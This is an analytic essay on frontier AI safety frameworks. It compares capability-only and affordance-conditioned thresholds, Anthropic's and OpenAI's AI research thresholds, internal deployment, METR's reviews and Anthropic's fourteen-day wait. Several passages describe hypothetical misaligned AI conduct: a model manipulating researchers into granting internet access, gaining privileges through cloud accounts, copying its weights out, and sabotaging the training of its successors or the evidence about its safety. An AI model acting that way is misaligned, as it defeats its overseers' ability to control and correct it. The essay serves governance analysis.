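# Capability-only and affordance-conditioned thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

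## What are capability thresholds and affordances?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to signs that one of its AI models could cause severe harm. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a framework. They word their thresholds differently, but all three have relied heavily on what a model can do and less on what it has access to in a particular use. Should safeguards depend on a model's abilities alone, or also on the tools, computing power and freedom from review it has in a given deployment? This question is most pressing inside the companies, where staff can use a new model for AI research before anyone outside has used it.

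METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and a first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major companies to lay out which safety measures they would take if they found certain "red-line" capabilities in their systems. Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

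### The if-then rule

Most frameworks are based on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, and further development if necessary, until they are.

The essay gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person to the point where they had a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That ability is the "tripwire". The developer may offer a model that has it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy could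 undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it. Models below the tripwire require neither protection, so people can accept the same commitment whether they expect dangerous models next year or never, which is much of its appeal.

It is harder to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire than to define it. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody is going to run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. They reason that a model that fails these is unlikely to manage the real task. Tests can also miss an ability that better prompting, further training or extra tools would have revealed. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the safeguards start when a model seems close to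 the tripwire.

A threshold based on capability gives the developer a short argument that a model below it is safe: the model cannot do the harm in question, whoever is using it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an "inability argument" and points out that it no longer justifies deployment once a model reaches the threshold. Capability is also easier to evaluate than risk itself, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which treats it as an imperfect proxy for risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by 96 experts, accepts capabilities as one indicator among several and adds that "capability assessment is not a full risk assessment".

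### Capability, propensity and affordances

A model's capability is what it is able to do. A capability test leaves out the model's propensity and its affordances. Propensity here means how likely the model is to attempt something harmful or unauthorised when it could. Affordances are the means of acting that a deployment gives the model: tools, permissions, network access, compute, parallel copies, and time without review.

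The literature usually defines a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. This definition comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts the definition and adds examples, such as a model that knows how to write and send an email but cannot send one without an email account.

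Propensity is easy to confuse with capability because a refusal looks much like an inability. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It usually declined requests for harmful content, but users who "jailbroke" it with prompts that got around its training obtained the content anyway, so it already had the capability. Propensity is also harder to test. An evaluator can establish a dangerous capability by eliciting it once, in any setting, but establishing a propensity requires knowing what the model does across a representative sample of settings, and the space of possible settings is very large.

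Suppose an AI company uses the same coding model in two ways. In the first, an engineer pastes a broken function into a chat window, the model returns a corrected version as text, and the engineer decides whether to run it. In the second, the model runs inside an agent program, a loop that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue. The company has given this agent credentials for its computing cluster, and the agent can open files, start training jobs and keep working overnight. The model has the same weights in both settings, and so the same abilities and tendencies from training, but its affordances differ. If it writes a command that would delete a dataset, the engineer has a chance to catch the mistake in the first setting, while in the second the command may run and delete the data.

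The distinction is less clear in practice than in this example. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, but a developer has to give a model tools to measure how well it uses them. Prompts also make the distinction harder to draw. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model with no skill at cyberattacks whose system prompt includes the manual for an attack program. The model may gain the skill by reading the manual. They therefore prefer to assess the whole AI system, meaning the model together with its prompts and any database it draws on, rather than the model alone.

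### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The word "capability" itself hides a difference, and Sharkey and colleagues divide it in three.

*Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, although nobody can currently talk to it. *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that has the absolute capability to browse the web but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability. *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could come to do by using its current affordances to obtain more. The paper's example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. With a browser, it can find an online calculator, which makes the addition a reachable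 capability.

Applied to the coding model, the three notions come out like this:

| | Chat window | Agent with cluster credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capabilities | Everything it could do with any tools and access | The same |
| Contextual capabilities | Writing code and advice as text | Running code, opening files, starting jobs |
| Reachable capabilities | Whatever it could do if it talked the engineer into running code or granting access | That, plus whatever it could do with passwords, accounts or machines it can get at from the cluster |

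A capability threshold is, in effect, an attempt to measure the top row. An example is the highest biological threshold in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. One way a model can meet this threshold is if someone *can* connect it to equipment and have it complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention, whether or not anyone has made that connection.

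The bottom row shows why a list of permissions is an unreliable guide to what a deployed model can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials. It could use these abilities to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges, without anyone granting those privileges separately. A system can also gain access through people. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal it uses to talk to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it an internet connection, so its reachable capabilities are much greater than its contextual ones.

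Capability and affordances are independent in principle, and Sharkey and colleagues draw them as separate axes. But they expect the two to become correlated at high levels of capability, because a very capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and is more likely to be able to copy its weights out of the developer's control. Restricting access therefore does less to contain a strong model than a weak one. Developers also lack a complete list of what their models could do, because behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but cannot conclusively show that it is absent.

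### What triggers an assessment, and how strong must safeguards be?

Arguments about thresholds often conflate two decisions. A developer must decide what will make it stop and assess a model, and what will determine how strong the safeguards must be. Each decision can depend on capability, affordances or both.

The developer of the coding model could assess it when it passes a certain score on tests of AI research skill, then apply the same safeguards wherever it runs, whether in the chat window or as the cluster agent. Both the trigger and the safeguards would then depend only on capability. Alternatively, the developer could keep that trigger but vary the safeguards, with ordinary logging for the chat window, and live monitoring plus human approval of large jobs for the agent. The trigger would still be a capability threshold, but the strength of the safeguards would depend on affordances.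 The developer could also change the trigger and reassess the model whenever somebody proposes to give it new credentials, even if no test score has changed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend a rule of this last kind, with an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances, and more demanding audits as either capability or affordances increase.

Someone who wants to keep capability as the threshold and someone who wants safeguards to scale with autonomy may agree, if the first means that capability should trigger safeguards and the second means that autonomy should determine how strong they are. They disagree if the first also means that every deployment of a model above the threshold needs the same protection, or if the second means that a very capable model with few permissions needs no assessment.

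Existing documents already combine capabilities and affordances. In the Carnegie Endowment example, the tripwire concerns only capability. The "then" part requires that determined users fail to get the dangerous advice, and what it takes to meet that requirement depends on who can use the model and how. A service open to millions of anonymous customers would presumably need more than a tool for a dozen vetted employees. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatory developers run light evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by affordances as well as by time, training compute or stage of development. But the risk tiers they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable are based on capabilities, and may also include propensities and other measures. NVIDIA's framework departs further from capability-only thresholds, since its risk categories depend, according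 to METR's summary, on the model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy together.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The broader sense is more useful here, because a company can sell a model to the public and also run it in-house with permissions that no customer gets.

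AI companies have new models internally before they release them, sometimes for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Stix and colleagues see reasons for these periods to grow longer. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more in-house than on sale. Keeping the model in-house also prevents competitors from using it.

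A model needs a good deal of access to do useful AI research. It needs compute to run experiments, and it must be able to read and write the training code to improve it. Stix and colleagues sort these permissions into reading, writing and executing, roughly as a file system does. They think it plausible that future systems will hold many of them at once, enough to propose an idea, code it, run the experiment and merge the result into the company's codebase. In the extreme case, a model could have permission to change its own weights, the training of its successor, or the mechanisms that oversee either. They describe a best practice in which a human engineer reviews model-written code, but they doubt that human review can keep up as the volume grows.

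The safeguards may differ as well. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and which companies do not release to the public. Because safeguards often reduce performance somewhat, there is pressure to loosen them for staff. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. When they wrote in April 2025, they had no public evidence of what access any company's internal models had, so they inferred what was likely from the work involved.

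Their argument does show why the main check should not be at public release. Sharkey and colleagues had already argued that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly matches differences in a system's affordances. That match can fail for a model that does AI research, because an agent on the company's cluster may have wider access months before launch than the public product will ever have.

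## What do Anthropic's AI research thresholds measure, and what follows when one is met?

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Under the early versions, Anthropic tested what a single model could do on its own, whereas under the latest it mainly estimates how fast its models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI. This estimate comes with fewer fixed obligations than the old tests did.

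### From replication tests to the pace of progress

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Security at ASL-2 should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 should keep most non-state groups from stealing a model's weights, and ASL-4 should keep states from doing so.

Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research. Its closest equivalent was a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached this threshold would have moved automatically to stricter standards. Anthropic tested for it with placeholder tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic (2026) concedes on its policy updates page that it replaced these tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring it to change the text as well. According to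 *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which compares the first two versions, the protections in version 1.0 aimed at "containment". That meant guarding against theft of the weights and also against a model copying its own weights out of the company, though ASL-3 hardly covered self-copying. The protections in version 2.0 dealt only with security.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade in safeguards. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and had come to believe that models at that level did not need ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Such systems might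 produce advances faster than the company could evaluate them, and might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) split this threshold in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reaches the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines more computing power with better algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold, the new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training compute. Anthropic would treat both thresholds as safely out of reach for any model that could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks by itself.

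In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. It described the acceleration threshold as AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in what AI systems can do or the productivity of the researchers who build them. Version 3.1, released in April, specified the rate of progress.

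Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant AI help, and also with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
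- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continued trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. More staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity do not count.

### What it takes to double the rate

In Anthropic's worked example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate fits two years of growth into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, if compute grows by a factor *c* and efficiency by a factor *a*, effective compute grows by *ca* in an ordinary year and by (*ca*)² at double the rate.

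In this example, the bar is higher than the word "double" suggests. If compute keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold, or three ordinary years' worth, in one year to bring the total to 81. AI that only doubled the pace of algorithmic work would bring the total to 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half times the normal rate. A company could also reach 81 without any help from AI by increasing its training compute 27-fold, which is why Anthropic needs the second condition.

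Doubling the productivity of every researcher would not be enough either, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress. METR, the testing organisation, spent eleven weeks examining AI research inside Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Over the year from October 2025, however, the capabilities of Anthropic's models grew at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while 1.9 is an average over a period when most of the work used weaker ones. Even so, a threshold based on productivity would have produced a very different result.

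The replacement test is a capability threshold, although its cost limit means that it also depends on the price of running the model. The acceleration test is an outcome threshold. Anthropic cannot apply it to one model in isolation, because it measures the change from one model to the next, which depends on how the company uses its models. If two companies had the same model and only one of them let thousands of copies run experiments, only that company would be likely to see its progress double. Affordances therefore affect whether Anthropic meets the threshold, but the threshold does not specify which affordances Anthropic may grant, or with what protections.

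The threshold can also miss heavy reliance on AI. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing, but would have been dramatically slower without AI. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because other factors might keep offsetting the acceleration. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But in such a case AI agents could be doing most of the company's research, with all the access that requires, while the measured rate of progress stayed flat.

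### What Anthropic promised to do

The obligations changed along with the wording.

| Version | What meets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Automatic move to stricter standards |
| 2.0 (2024) | Ability to significantly advance AI development | The safeguards that the policy pairs with the threshold |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-4: automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" on misalignment |
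| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
| 3.4 (2026) | Replacing all research staff, or a doubled rate of progress due to automation | Company plans for security, logging, alignment tests and reporting, with delays to development only in certain competitive situations |

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic said it was still working out which further thresholds would call for ASL-4. The 2025 versions were more definite, and they required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under version 2.2 (2025), if a model needed ASL-3 protection that was not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or, if security was the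 problem, delete the weights, though it expected this to be rarely necessary. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

These were firm rules, but the security standard was a poor match for the danger. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the threats behind AI R&D-4 generally involved AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, not anyone stealing the weights. Better protection of the weights does little to stop an agent that already has legitimate access to the training code. The affirmative case was the part of the requirement that addressed this threat. It was in effect a safety case that gave evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, described the monitoring in place, and explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

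Since version 2.0, Anthropic had also let some safeguards vary with the deployment. Systems open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to break their protections, while internal use, safety testing and use by trusted outsiders required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. This requirement was affordance-conditioned in a sense, but it depended on how far Anthropic trusted the model's users. It addressed misuse and did not require more protection when the model itself had more permissions.

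Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore would not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also now considers lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and asks instead for "strong arguments" that a developer has contained the risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic author, anticipates that some people will resent the move away from hard commitments, and replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It could, but publicly revising a rule is harder for a company than missing a target it never called binding.

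For the AI R&D threshold, version 3.4 lists Anthropic's plans to carry out "moonshot" security research and to bring together its logs of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments, internal tests that find more ways past its safeguards than outside bug hunters do, and Risk Reports with an independent reviewer. According to a footnote, the list summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, and adds no new ones. Many of the items come from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes the goals in that document as public goals, "not hard commitments".

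Anthropic's firmest commitments concern "highly capable" models, which are those it concludes have crossed the AI R&D threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

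### The threshold that depends on access

Version 3.4 contains one threshold that includes affordances. The threshold column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the row on misaligned AI covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

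Reliance and access depend on how a model is deployed. A highly deceptive model would not meet this threshold if nobody relied on it and it had no access to anything important. A simple script with broad access to the cluster would not meet it either. The wording covers any access a system has, intended or not. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems widely used inside major AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The changelog lists no revision of this threshold between versions 3.3 and 3.4.

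The recommended safeguards also address affordances. A developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rely mostly on what the models cannot do. As that becomes harder to defend, Anthropic expects developers to add internal compartments, code review, restrictions on use, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive. Anthropic does not say how much access is "extensive", or which safeguard an agent needs before it may, for instance, edit training code. It promises that its own Risk Reports will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it.

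This emphasis on use fits Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting the policy. In 2023, Anthropic explained, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and take many steps on their own, and each of these abilities had brought new risks.

### What Risk Reports must disclose about internal use

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, along with any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Deploying an internal model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is always enough to bring it into scope, whatever its test scores.

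For each model in scope, the report must describe the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and how well they work. Anthropic must also assess the risk that remains after those safeguards, say whether it thinks a threshold has been crossed, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must then track and report any noteworthy changes to the practices it described.

Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports, but its next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Neither rule requires publication before Anthropic starts using the model. The policy also does not call for a list of the permissions that internal agents hold.

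Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated R&D at "low", but a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judges that it did so with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models. Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was initially sceptical of these reports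 but changed his mind because they contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed the section on automated R&D in both Risk Reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk of Opus 4.6, or any of Anthropic's less capable models, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still have been right, since the criticism was of the argument for it. Anthropic responded with planned revisions. METR (2026) then updated its review to account for them and expected the public report to change accordingly.

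Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI R&D threshold, which it calls an "early warning threshold". An early warning should come while the risk is still low, so a low risk rating is no evidence that Anthropic has not reached the threshold.

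The disagreement was over a very small margin. Anthropic had written in August that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence in its wider assessment differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi quotes her as saying that the threshold looked "already" crossed.

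No available measurement could have settled this. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be well below or well above the threshold. The estimate also depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once recent internal models were added. Outsiders who saw only the public releases would have had a weaker case for any acceleration.

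Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. In a wider assessment, METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and found that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also reported that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants.

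Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

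The argument about other developers is serious, but Anthropic is asking readers to accept a close judgment without seeing some of the findings that mattered most to METR's view of the risk. Outside review helps because METR saw the material and could disagree in public. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It also requires a review, which may be private, when one is requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's board.

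### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to describe the risks of its business. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold. In the amendment of 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It distinguished this basis from anything it had observed in its current models.

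The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report released with the model, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic states that it does not believe this model has met the threshold, though with some uncertainty, and that the model does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The two documents are consistent because the words "observe or expect" let Anthropic meet the acceleration test on a forecast, and the forecast concerns models it has yet to finish or build.

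Allowing this is reasonable because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is complete, so a company that waited for them would strengthen its safeguards too late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. The filing, as Zinner describes it, does not identify the future models, the acceleration that Anthropic expects from them or the date. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

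Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy's text gives little support for the claim that the threshold activated Anthropic's security protocols, which appears in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on a Gizmodo report.

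Several of the measures that the policy links to the threshold were already under way or complete. Anthropic had launched its moonshot security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for internal testing on 6 October, five weeks before the filing. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards and compared the results with those of outside bug hunters. METR published its review of the August Risk Report on 5 November. The determination cannot have caused any of these steps, but they count in Anthropic's favour as preparation, since a company that expects to reach a threshold should have its safeguards ready beforehand.

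The stronger obligations may not apply yet. The automatic requirement for an external review and the promises to delay development both depend on a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as one only if Anthropic concludes that the particular model crosses the threshold. The determination of 10 November was about the company's rate of progress and future models, and the only model Anthropic assessed by name that week had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic could reasonably read its policy as requiring nothing new until a model does, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests an external review, which it can do at any time. The promise for a company in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger that promise, but only with clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

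The 2025 policy, version 2.2, was stricter, requiring at least ASL-4 security, which means protection against states, for a model able to cause dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 recommends security of roughly that strength for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic does not promise to meet those recommendations alone.

### A limit on use for fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more specific restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it commits to waiting 14 days after training before using that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls the rule an "experiment" in the passage, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

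Capability triggers the waiting period, which applies only to a model that advances the frontier. The wait restricts how Anthropic uses the model, which is just as capable before the wait ends as after. During the wait, Anthropic may test the model or use it for anything except capabilities research. This is similar to the arrangement described earlier for the coding model, in which capability determines when safeguards start and the deployment determines what they are. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent for a model that has crossed the AI R&D threshold.

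Amodei's reason for the delay is that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He said Anthropic might lengthen the delay, which is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends in the same essay for a legal requirement. The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it did so to meet a higher standard of safety and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents all the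 voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop this race altogether, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement took off, so the six waits would total 84 days. The actual delay could be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, losing only the new model's advantage over it.

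Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. An agent that repairs the company's training software or speeds up its experiments may be contributing to the next model even if nobody assigned it that goal. The rule therefore depends on Anthropic knowing what its internal agents are working on. The comprehensive logging it lists among its plans for the AI R&D threshold could be one way to find out.

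## When do OpenAI's rules for internal use apply?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, sets its thresholds for AI research by what a model can do and how much it speeds up progress. At the lower threshold, the only specific requirement is better security. OpenAI's one rule about misaligned models in large-scale internal use is in the cybersecurity category instead, and in 2026 the company and its critics disagreed about when that rule applies. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring rules that depend partly on whether a model has tools, but does not appear to have added them to its framework yet.

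### High and Critical self-improvement

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included self-improvement in a broader category, "model autonomy", along with self-replication and acting alone over long periods.

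Each category has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For self-improvement they are as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What meets it | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months |
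| What follows | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. This implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

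OpenAI's fivefold speed-up may be closer to Anthropic's doubling than it sounds, because the two companies measure from different baselines. Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without significant AI help, while OpenAI compares it with progress in 2024. If more computing power alone had doubled OpenAI's pace since then, AI would need to add only a factor of 2.5 to bring the total to five. It is unclear whether that would count, because the model must be "causing" the faster improvement and OpenAI does not say how to divide the credit between AI and other factors. OpenAI also does not say how to judge whether two steps in progress are equivalent.

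OpenAI calls the faster pace a "lagging indicator". At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would already have produced about three new generations. The research-scientist agent is meant to be the leading indicator. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models it *forecasts* will reach Critical, which has a similar effect to "observe or expect" in Anthropic's policy.

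The High threshold is also worded as an effect, the model's impact on the company's researchers, but OpenAI has judged it by testing individual models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports two tests of self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. In one, the model had to reproduce changes to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests checked the result. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. It scored close to its predecessor on the first test and slightly lower on the second, so OpenAI ruled out High. Neither test measures how much more researchers get done with the model, which is what the threshold describes.

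### Before deployment or during development

OpenAI generally requires a model at the High level to have adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

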